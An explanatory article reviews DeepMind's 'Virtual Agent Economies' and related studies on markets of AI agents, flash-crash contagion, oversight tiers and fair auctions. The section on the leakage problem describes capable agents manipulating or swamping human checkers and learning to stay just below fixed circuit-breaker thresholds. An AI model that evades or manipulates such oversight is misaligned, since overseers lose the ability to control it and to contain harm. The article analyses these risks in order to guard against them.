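# "Virtual Agent Economies": Google DeepMind researchers' proposal for sandbox economies of AI agents

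## What the paper argues

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, is a position paper about markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as using software, negotiating or paying. The authors think that these agents are starting to form an unplanned economy, and that it will be tied to the human economy closely enough for problems in one to spread to the other. They want people to design the agent economy's boundary, rules and incentives before it takes shape by itself.

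The seven authors are Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Joel Z. Leibo, Julian Jacobs, William A. Cunningham, Iason Gabriel and Simon Osindero. All work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and Cunningham also works at the University of Toronto. They posted the paper on 12 September 2025, with a disclaimer that the opinions are personal and not necessarily those of their organisations. "Virtual Agent Economies" draws on economics, political philosophy and computer science to sketch what a well-run agent economy might look like. It contains no experiments, and most of its proposals are qualified with "may" or "could".

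### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program, which keeps the model running over time and on task. A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, but if a user wants a flight, an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the form and pay.

To trade, agents need to communicate with one another and connect to other people's software. "Virtual Agent Economies" cites two protocols (shared technical rules for exchanging messages) as signs that the means to do both are arriving. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to software. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* by Anthropic, the AI company behind it. With MCP, a developer puts a standard interface on a database or tool, and any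 AI application that follows the standard can use it.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to each other. It is one of two protocols the paper cites, and it was launched in April 2025 by Google, the researchers' own employer. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. An agent publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable description of what it can do. Another agent, the client, reads the card, picks the agent best suited to a job and sends it a task. The two exchange messages until the work is complete, which can take moments or days, and the client receives the result. In the announcement's hiring example, a manager tells an agent to find software engineers, that agent enlists others to look for candidates, and a further agent runs the background checks.

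An A2A extension for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol, followed soon after. More than 60 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support for A2A itself had grown from about 50 organisations to over 150 in a year. Google and Anthropic have each donated their protocol, and the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both, according to its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

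### A sandbox that may have no walls

Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting system a *sandbox economy*, which they define as "a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another". The word "sandbox" is a little misleading, because in computing it normally means a sealed space where a program can run without affecting anything else, while a sandbox economy may be completely open. They say they chose the word because it hints at their aim of having agents operate safely inside the system.

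"Virtual Agent Economies" classifies sandbox economies by their origin and permeability. An emergent economy arises unplanned as many people adopt agents, while people build an intentional one deliberately. Permeability is how much the sandbox and human economies can affect each other. The paper first presents it as a choice between sealed and porous, but soon concedes that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless. Permeability is therefore a matter of degree, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point.

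Origin and permeability can vary independently, which gives four combinations. "Virtual Agent Economies" describes these only in general terms, and the concrete cases below do not come from the paper.

*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that an **emergent and permeable** economy is much the same as agents taking part in the existing human economy. Mastercard's "Agent Pay", for example, involves no separate market. Consumers' agents can use it to pay retailers and parking tickets, as Roberts (2026) describes in *AI agents are shopping like never before*.

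The week-long marketplace in Anthropic's *Project Deal* is an example of an **intentional and permeable** economy. In December 2025, the company gave each participating employee in its San Francisco office an agent with $100 to spend. The agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude, advertised and haggled over the employees' belongings and made 186 deals. The employees then handed over the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

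*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes an **intentional and impermeable** sandbox economy, where problems inside the sandbox don't affect jobs outside it. In the simulation, 100 agents sustain a town's economy over simulated weeks. A ledger conserves money in every transaction, so the researchers can trace how prices, wages and wealth respond to shocks.

An **emergent and impermeable** economy is the hardest type to find an example of. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that some separation might arise naturally if people and AI systems found it awkward to transact with each other. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial example. Agents in a simulation learned by trial and error to produce and trade goods at prices that reflected local supply, and some carried goods between areas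 to buy low and sell high. The trading was emergent, but the researchers had built the simulation in which it took place. A hypothetical case that fits better is one where agents at several firms start swapping computing time for data lookups and track what they owe each other in credits that no shop accepts. Even this economy would not be completely impermeable, because somebody has to pay for the electricity the agents use.

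The same market can also be run with a more or less permeable boundary. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices brought in books and their agents traded them, with the aim that everyone would take one home. This live market was permeable. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. These re-runs presumably moved no books, so they were close to sealed.

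### From flexible capital to an unplanned economy

Tomašev and colleagues begin their case for designing an agent economy by arguing that AI agents could be "flexible" capital, meaning equipment for production that can do many kinds of mental work across industries. Most inventions, such as the loom, have raised productivity in only one or a few narrow domains at a time. The same underlying AI system, by contrast, might both draft contracts and check invoices. If they are right, adoption will not stay within one trade.

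Common protocols then let these agents deal with agents from other companies. One firm's agent can find another firm's agent, give it a task and pay it, without an engineer building a connection between the two. Once many agents, people and ordinary programs create value through such transactions, the authors say, the result is essentially a market.

Nobody is in charge of that market as a whole. Each firm decides about its own agents, and it is easiest to connect them to the shops, banks and money that already exist. The default is therefore an emergent and highly permeable economy. Most of the paper depends on this claim, which the researchers acknowledge is an assumption. They do not estimate how large such an economy will be or when it will arrive.

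Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them as they act. "Virtual Agent Economies" therefore argues that guardrails are urgent and have to be in place beforehand. It argues against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because the harm could be done before anyone steps in, and by then businesses and customers would depend on the arrangements that caused it.

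The prediction has held up fairly well in the year since publication. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts in October 2026 that agent commerce had reached "a bit of a turning point", though he has a product to sell. He said that industry leaders had expected a year earlier that protocols such as MCP would be the foundation of this commerce, but that it took off because personal agents for ordinary consumers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, suddenly became popular. The protocols may therefore have mattered less than "Virtual Agent Economies" suggests. This doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion, because consumer agents go directly to ordinary shops, which makes the economy even more permeable.

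Agents are clearly entering the human economy without a master plan, but it is hard to tell how much genuine trade they do there. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on a single blockchain, Base. In July, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, had already warned against treating such counts as a measure of adoption. They studied payments on the same blockchain made through x402, a widely used payment protocol for agents. An intermediary covers the transaction fee, and the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment, so anyone who wants a high count can produce one almost for free.

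### A boundary that nobody controls

Tomašev and colleagues say that no single actor controls permeability, which determines how separate the agent economy is. In the sentence just before, they call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable". The two statements are compatible only if "controllable" means controllable by many parties acting together. They call permeability a collective property, one that results from human choices without anyone choosing it, and cite the economist Thomas Schelling on this point.

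Suppose one bank lets its customers' agents spend only from a small, separate balance, so that any trouble can't reach their savings. A rival bank lets agents pay straight from the main account, and customers who like the convenience move there. The cautious bank has lost business, and the economy as a whole is about as permeable as before. If every bank imposed the limit, none would lose customers to the others, but no bank can make that happen alone. Permeability also depends, as "Virtual Agent Economies" notes, on the share of all economic activity that passes through agents, and no bank controls that share either.

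An economy can become highly permeable without any agreement, and this default is hard to leave because keeping permeability low requires firms that compete for the same customers to agree.

The backers of A2A include direct rivals, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), AI companies are working together on further protocols so that their agents can communicate. But this cooperation is rather weak evidence that the same companies would agree on a boundary. A firm gains partners as soon as it adopts a common standard, whereas accepting a boundary means giving up some trade to help keep a crisis from spreading, which benefits everybody, including the firms that refused. Agreement on a boundary would probably take regulators, and the authors ask for legislation alongside the technology.

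### Paying an assistant to give way

The most detailed scenario in "Virtual Agent Economies" is about booking a holiday. Two travellers want the same accommodation for the same date. Agent A acts for one and agent B for the other, and both deal with a third agent, C, to make the booking. A and B each know their own user's preferences (one cares more about the beach, the other about public transport) and what other errands that user has pending, so A can weigh this room against its user's other errands. A yields, and B pays A in a currency made for AI agents. A can later spend that money to get its way on something that matters more to its user.

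The paper gives no figures, but suppose this room, compared with the next best, is worth 30 credits to A's user and 50 to B's. If B pays A 40 credits for the room, A's user is 10 credits better off than if A had taken it, and B's user is 10 credits better off than without it. Any price between 30 and 50 credits benefits both users, and the price only determines how they split the total gain of 20 credits.

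The idea is appealing because a first-come, first-served website gives the room to whoever clicks first, even if the other person wanted it far more. Two strangers would never bother to bargain over something so small, but agents could do so with almost no effort. Across millions of errands, such small trades could add up to a good deal of satisfaction that people miss out on today.

But the scenario has gaps. C faces two eager buyers, and nothing stops the hotel from raising its price and keeping the 20 credits. If agents earn credits by giving way, an agent can also profit by bidding for rooms its user would never book. The price within the range depends on which agent bargains better, so the user with the more capable assistant has an advantage.

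The other two scenarios have the same structure. In science, agents working for different organisations pay one another for access to data, simulators and laboratory tools, much as funders allocate grants today but faster and in smaller amounts. In robotics, one robot pays another nearby to do a job. The second robot may pay an online agent with a wider view of the area to advise it on whether the offer is fair.

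### What the authors recommend

Tomašev and colleagues close with five recommendations:

1. **Liability law.** Treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company.
2. **Open standards.** Let agents from any provider find each other, negotiate and transact securely.
3. **Tiered oversight.** Have AI overseers watch the market and freeze suspicious activity at once, and send the hardest cases to people.
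4. **Pilots.** Try small agent economies under regulators' supervision, for example to run a university campus's energy grid.
5. **Worker support.** Combine training with a stronger safety net, because retraining has limits.

"Virtual Agent Economies" calls for both open standards and containment, and these goals are in tension. Standards that make it easier for agents to transact also make it easier for problems to spread into the wider economy, unless the boundary holds where agents use ordinary money. Payment extensions such as A2A's are designed to cross the boundary at those points.

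"Virtual Agent Economies" rests its larger case on three questions that it leaves open. The first is whether a boundary, perhaps with a separate currency for agents, can keep a flash crash (a sudden collapse caused by automated traders reacting to one another faster than people can intervene) out of the human economy. The second is whether giving every user the same starting budget for bids makes trade between a strong agent and a weak one fair. The third is whether people can set a market's rewards so that agents pursuing those rewards also work toward an agreed public goal.

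## Can a boundary contain a crash?

A boundary could slow the spread of a crash from an agent economy to the human one, but it probably couldn't protect the people whose agents were trading. Tomašev and colleagues base their warning on high-frequency trading, in which computer programs buy and sell financial assets within fractions of a second, and cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in the United States as an example.

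### How the 2010 crash spread

Within a few minutes that afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 1,010 points for the day, or roughly 9%. It rebounded just as quickly, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group runs the exchange where the trouble started. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by the staff of two American regulators, which runs roughly as follows:

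1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of American shares.
2. A program did the selling. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. Some traders make money from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down as well.
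4. High-frequency traders began buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, as the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. It raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells more when volume rises.
5. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the futures market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and then recovered.
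6. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had stood at 2:40. Many of these trades were for ordinary investors. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the futures trades account by account and found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. But they and the other intermediaries couldn't hold many contracts. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

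The crash also crossed a boundary of sorts, between the separate markets for futures and shares. The pause in one market did not stop trading in the other. Traders active in both carried the fall across because they profited from doing so. Agents that could trade on both sides of a partition between two agent markets would have the same incentive.

### How agents could repeat it

AI agents may be more likely than human traders to act the same way at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, points out that many firms may run copies of the same agent. The copies would make the same mistakes at the same time, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

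*Virtual Agent Economies* doesn't trace how a crash among agents could reach the human economy. Suppose thousands of businesses have agents that buy and resell computing time. One large agent sells off its stock, the price drops, and the other agents, which follow similar instructions, sell too. If the agents trade in dollars, their owners immediately run short of dollars and may have to sell other assets or delay paying suppliers.

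A crash can also spread without any money crossing the boundary, and controls on currency exchange don't prevent that. If a shop's ordering agent runs out of funds, the shop gets no deliveries, even if the agent was trading in a currency that only agents use.

### Separate markets and a separate currency

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests dividing the agent economy into partly isolated markets, so that a failure in one is less likely to reach the others. Several specialised currencies, each for a different community or goal, could have a similar effect. The authors also expect that high-risk sectors may have to test their agents in a sealed sandbox first.

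The paper's other main remedy is an agent currency. Regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money, with some human oversight. A company might buy credits to give its agent a computing budget, or turn credits back into money so that the agent can act in the outside world. "Virtual Agent Economies" doesn't set a limit on these exchanges, but its discussion of local community currencies mentions the option of keeping exchange "at a fairly low limit".

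Suppose agents hold one billion credits worth $1 each, and the rules let holders exchange at most 2% of all credits per day. If a crash halves the price, holders can exchange up to 20 million credits at 50 cents each on the first day. Only about $10 million can leave the agent economy that day, but the fall in price has already lost the holders $500 million.

The cap slows the flow of money but does not protect the owners. It would take 50 days for all the credits to leave, which gives regulators time to find the fault and spares the exchange a sudden demand for dollars. But if the owners are ordinary businesses, the human economy suffers the $500 million loss immediately. A cap may even encourage a run, since holders who know that only 2% of credits can leave each day have a reason to queue at the first rumour. The cap also stops working if a bank lends dollars against credits, because the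 bank then shares in the loss.

### How agents pay today

The payment systems that companies have built for agents so far mostly carry money that people also use. Mastercard's Agent Pay is one example. Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, names Mastercard and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies building systems that let software pay without a human at the checkout. In August 2026, Coinbase began letting businesses on Coinbase Business accept payments from agents, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026). The next month Block, which owns Square and Cash App, joined the foundation that promotes the x402 payment protocol, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

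When AI agents pay in cryptocurrency, they mostly use a token that is practically a dollar, not a separate agent currency. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, puts the share of agent payments made in USDC at 98.8%. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at $1. The figure presumably leaves out card payments, and counts of agent payments are easy to inflate, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues warned. Even if the true share is much lower, agents are paying with a token that people also hold, which is the highly permeable default that *Virtual Agent Economies* predicted.

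The same concentration could also help regulators. If most payments run through one token and a few card networks, a rule for a handful of companies would affect most agents. The collective-action problem may therefore be easier to solve for payments than for the agent economy as a whole.

### Overseers at machine speed

In the body of *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues divide the oversight of agents into three tiers:

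- **AI overseers** watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider risk.
- **Automated adjudicators** examine what the overseers flag. They can put a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather data.
- **Human experts** decide the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

The paper's recommendations have only two tiers, with no separate adjudicator between the overseers' alarm and the freeze. An adjudicator can catch some false alarms before anything freezes, but the check takes time, and in the 2010 flash crash buyers vanished within minutes.

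The five-second pause is good evidence that an automatic halt can work, but some shares kept falling afterwards, which is equally good evidence that a halt has to cover every connected market. Halts also carry a risk that *Virtual Agent Economies* says little about. If a false alarm leads overseers to freeze the agents that order a hospital's supplies, the freeze could cause the damage they were trying to prevent.

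### The leakage problem

A fully sealed sandbox would be useless, and a fully open one would just be the existing economy, so the proposal depends on sandboxes that are partly open. *Virtual Agent Economies* says that suitable guardrails can make a permeable sandbox relatively impermeable. If supervision counts as a guardrail, a well-regulated ordinary market might also qualify as a sandbox, so part of the dispute is about how to define "sandbox".

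In December 2025, four of the seven authors and Sébastien Krier described the middle of the scale in more detail in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Their main concern is that a network of agents could together reach human-level general abilities that none of its members has alone. They want to keep the agent market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect.

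"Virtual Agent Economies" then describes a "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let harm out. The paper acknowledges that human checks may fail, because capable agents could manipulate the checkers or swamp them with requests. If a thousand payments leave the market every minute and each check takes a minute, checking them all requires a thousand people working without a break.

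*Distributional AGI Safety* adds circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that slow or stop trading when risk indicators pass a threshold. They could range from raising transaction costs or limiting how often certain agents can act to pausing all non-essential activity. After a full halt, trading would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper also considers a tiny tax on each interaction between agents to discourage floods of transactions.

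Advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. "Virtual Agent Economies" therefore proposes varying the triggers and hiding them from participants. The exchange's trigger in 2010, by contrast, was a fixed range of 6 index points in either direction. Hidden triggers are harder to game, but they also make it harder for honest firms to plan and to tell whether a regulator applied the rule fairly.

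### Who pays for the damage

Tomašev and colleagues propose holding a coordinated group of agents liable as one entity because responsibility is hard to assign to its members. Courts already struggle to divide responsibility for one agent's action among its creator, the business that deployed it and its user. When several agents work together, the fault may lie in how they interacted.

Holding the whole group liable would suit a team of agents that jointly runs a supply chain. An injured customer could sue the group without proving which agent made the error. But the group would need money to pay. Hadfield and Koh make this point about the related idea of legal personhood for agents, which would require agents to have assets a court could seize. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.

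Group liability fits a flash crash badly. In 2010 the fund, the high-frequency traders and the traders who linked the two markets were strangers reacting to each other's prices, not a coordinated group. Insurance, which *Distributional AGI Safety* also recommends, seems more promising for such cases, because a common pool can compensate victims even when nobody can establish who was responsible.

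### Governing agents in existing markets

The alternative to a separate economy is to govern agents in existing markets. Hadfield and Koh assume that agents will act in ordinary markets and ask what institutions these markets would need, though they don't argue against sandboxes. A register could link each agent to a person or company legally accountable for it. Governments could license agents for fields such as finance and law, somewhat as they license professionals, and set minimum standards for training and testing. They might also restrict agents to approved platforms that allow monitoring.

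This approach starts with the markets where agents already operate. It needs no new currency, and regulators already have powers over banks, exchanges and shops. The 2010 crash supports it to some extent, because the safeguard that halted the fall in futures was a rule of an ordinary exchange.

But registration alone would not have prevented that crash, because the exchange's records already linked every trade to an account. Liability is limited too, because few legal systems, as Hadfield and Koh note, hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not foresee much of what it does.

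In practice the two approaches overlap. An approved platform that agents may not leave is a partition, and both camps want registered identities and monitoring. The main difference is the agent currency, which is also the hardest part to introduce now that agents pay in dollars.

### Changing the agents instead

Some of the risk may come from the agents themselves. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests this in a simulated market called "The Crash". Five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for up to 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads. Every day it sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. About 30 simulated consumers arrive per day, compare a limited number of firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

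The researchers ran each setting three times, so each bankruptcy rate covers 15 firms. When consumers compared three firms and nobody had told the firms to keep prices stable, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.94 |

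The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then raised its price. The Claude firms settled on a modest profit without any help.

Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms to act as "stabilizing firms", which never sell below cost even if their rivals do. When each consumer saw only one firm, three stabilizing firms reduced bankruptcy rates to 20% or less for all three models. When consumers compared three firms, the rates for Gemini and GPT stayed above 80% with three stabilizing firms. GPT's rate was higher than with no stabilizing firms, but the difference was only about three firms out of 15 and could be chance. When consumers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the stabilizing instructions.

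So letting consumers compare more firms made collapse more likely. That is a problem for agent commerce, because the main appeal of a shopping agent is that it can compare every offer. A well-behaved model is also not enough, since Claude's perfect record ended when the market's rules changed.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for keeping the market healthy as well as for profit. Among competing firms that had no stabilizing instructions, its presence raised the survival rate from 0% to 68%. Somebody would still have to persuade firms to use such agents, since a firm that refuses to cut its price can lose customers to one that does. Consumers would also pay for the stability. The price settled at about $2, twice the unit cost, though the lone survivors charged much more.

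These results are a good reason to test and train agents before they trade, with or without a boundary. Better agents make a collapse less likely, but the results don't show that they could replace a boundary, which limits how far a collapse spreads. "The Crash" can't test that because it has no second market, lenders or workers for a collapse to reach.

The simulation also moves more slowly than a flash crash. Firms set prices once a day, so a human manager could step in overnight. Some of the failures may come from the simulation's harsh rules, such as a 5% daily tax on cash. A firm that sold nothing and bought no stock would be bankrupt in about 50 days, and the tax makes it hard to save for a price war. Karten and colleagues think the complexity of real markets would probably make the failures worse. But it could also soften them, because customers who prefer one brand don't all leave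 when a rival is a cent cheaper.

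## Can equal budgets make trade between unequal agents fair?

An agent economy could make some people steadily richer at others' expense even if it never crashed, because some agents bargain better than others. Giving every user the same budget would stop some people from outspending others, but a weak agent could still waste its user's share.

### How an advantage could compound

Tomašev and colleagues worry about a feedback loop. People and companies with more money can pay for agents with more computing power and better data. Those agents win better deals, and the proceeds pay for even better agents. The researchers warn that this could end in an "algorithmically-enforced class structure".

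The loop works only if better agents win noticeably better deals and most people can't get those agents. If an agent costs $20 a month and saves its user $100, nearly everyone will buy it and the advantage will disappear. The loop is more plausible if the advantage keeps growing with spending, for instance because an agent does better the longer it runs on each deal, or if the advantage depends on private data that rivals can't buy.

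The researchers expect "high-frequency negotiation" to make the problem worse. Their term, modelled on high-frequency trading, refers to bargaining between agents at speeds and volumes people cannot match. Users would push for faster negotiation because each wants the best deal. The researchers see some good in this, since the extra computing power would go towards working out what people want and finding agreements. But more negotiation also gives stronger agents more chances to gain.

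Frequency alone doesn't increase the advantage, though. If a strong agent saves its user 5% on $10,000 of spending, that is $500 whether it makes ten deals or ten thousand. High-frequency negotiation matters more because it extends bargaining to things that now have a fixed price or no price at all, such as a place in a queue. It also lets the winner reinvest within hours. And it leaves less to luck, because a weak agent may come out ahead over ten deals but almost never over ten thousand.

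### Dworkin's auction

The remedy in *Virtual Agent Economies* builds on an idea from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In "Equality of Resources" (1981), Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything, and each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer sets a price for each item and adjusts the prices until everything sells and no two people want the same item at its price. Anyone can then change their bids or ask for an item to be split up, and the auction repeats until everyone is satisfied.

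The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. Everyone had the same number of shells and faced the same prices, so a survivor who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it. Some survivors may still be happier than others, because those who like scarce things get less for their shells.

Tomašev and colleagues propose such auctions for resources that agents share, such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and priority in a queue. Every user would get the same number of credits, and each agent would bid according to how much its user wanted each resource. An agent might need its user's approval for unusually high bids. Users could receive new credits at regular intervals, so that the division keeps up with their changing needs. In the researchers' version of the envy test, the bundle includes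 any leftover credits.

The budgets stay equal only if users can't buy more credits. But the paper's proposed agent currency could be exchanged for ordinary money under some conditions, so a rich user could buy more. Trade between agents can also make budgets unequal. In the holiday-booking scenario, one agent pays another to give way, and an agent that bargains well enters the next auction with more than an equal share. Credits that expire after each round would prevent this, but then the agent that gave way couldn't save its payment for something its user wanted more.

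### One share per person

Equal shares also give people a reason to create fake users. If each user gets 100 credits, someone who registers two extra accounts under false names gets 300. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as several.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. One of their examples, BrightID, maps people's connections to one another and accepts someone as unique based on their links to members it has already verified. The other, Worldcoin, uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's iris and turn the pattern into a code, so a second registration by the same person would produce a match. According to the paper, the system does not store the iris data itself.

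These checks don't show who controls the credits. A company could pay thousands of real people for the use of their accounts, and each account would pass. The checks could also exclude people who have no verified contacts or who refuse an eye scan, even though the auction is supposed to treat them as equals too.

### How a weak agent wastes an equal share

In this example, which is not from the paper, Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for 10 hours of computing time and 10 priority slots. Each agent gets a share of each resource in proportion to its bid, so an agent whose bid makes up 60% of all the credits bid on computing time gets 6 hours. Ana values an hour at 3 points and a slot at 1, while Ben values an hour at 1 point and a slot at 3.

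| What the agents bid | Ana's bundle, to Ana | Ben's bundle, to Ben | Ana's bundle, to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bids everything on what its user prefers | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben's bids 100 on hours; Ana's bids 99 on hours and 1 on slots | 24.9 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| Ben's bids 100 on slots; Ana's bids 1 on hours and 99 on slots | 35.0 | 15.1 | 24.9 |
| Each bids 75 on what its user prefers and 25 on the other | 25 | 25 | 15 |

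In the first row, Ana gets all the hours and Ben gets all the slots. Neither would want to swap, so the division passes the envy test.

In the second row, Ben's agent misjudges what he wants. It buys him about 5 hours and no slots, which he values at 5 points, but he would value Ana's bundle at 35. The division fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal and nobody cheated. Ana is also worse off, because Ben's agent drives up the price of the hours she wanted.

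In the third row, Ben still ends up envious even though his agent has perfect information about his tastes. Ana's agent predicts that nobody else will bid on hours, so it buys all ten for one credit and spends the other 99 on slots. Ben gets only half the slots, although he wants them three times as much as Ana does.

In the last row, the two agents are equally shrewd. Neither can gain by changing only its own bids, and neither user envies the other. But each user gets 5 points less than in the first row, so passing the envy test doesn't guarantee a good result.

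Some of this trouble comes from dividing everything after a single round of bids. Dworkin's survivors can see a provisional result and bid again, which would let Ben correct the mistake in the second row if somebody noticed it. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a version of the envy test in which the agents, rather than their users, compare the bundles. Suppose Ben's agent bid everything on hours because it thought slots were worthless to him. It would prefer Ben's 5.03 hours to Ana's 4.97 and report no envy. A reliable test would require asking Ben himself, which is slow.

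Dworkin did not expect the auction alone to keep people equal, because the more talented survivors would get richer once they began to produce and trade. He proposed taxing and compensating people according to the insurance they would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of lacking talent. A weak agent is similar bad luck, at least for users who can't afford a better one. Users who didn't know how good their agents would be might well buy insurance against getting a bad one. This could mean extra credits for users with weak agents or a decent public agent for everyone. The public agent seems better, because extra credits don't help much if the agent wastes them.

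### What happens when agents bargain

There is fairly strong evidence that more capable agents get better deals. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost.

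When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, or $2,980 on a $20,000 car. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 points, or $520 on the same car.

A better agent may therefore be worth more to a shop than to a shopper, perhaps because the seller knows the wholesale cost. If so, the widest gap could be between businesses and their customers, and giving every user equal credits would do little to narrow it.

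Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers' agents with large budgets could settle too early, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price, while agents with less to spend won larger discounts on the same products. This only partly fits the feared loop, since a richer user can buy a better agent but may get worse deals by giving it more to spend. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so the gaps between the agents people use today may be smaller.

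Anthropic's Project Deal, published in April 2026, also tested unequal agents with equal budgets of $100 each. Besides the market in which the 69 employees exchanged real goods, the researchers ran three parallel versions with simulated deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants didn't know about this.

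For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so a user with a weak model probably couldn't compensate by giving it such instructions.

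The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

The participants may also have cared more about what they got than about a couple of dollars. The researchers asked them to rank their bundles from all the runs. This is close to an envy test, except that people ranked only their own bundles instead of comparing them with other people's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

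Project Deal shows that equal budgets don't make bargaining equal, but it is weaker evidence about Dworkin's auction, because the employees started with different belongings and each pair of agents settled its own price. In an auction with common prices, Haiku's user and Opus's user would pay the same for an hour of computing time. That would remove the advantage from haggling, though a better agent could still bid more wisely.

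### The advantage of answering first

The speed of an offer can matter more than its quality. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors through businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. If real agents behave like this, high-frequency negotiation will reward businesses for faster replies rather than better or cheaper products.

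This is an argument for auctions, because an auctioneer can collect all the bids before comparing them. An ordinary marketplace could do something similar by holding offers for a minute and then showing them together in random order.

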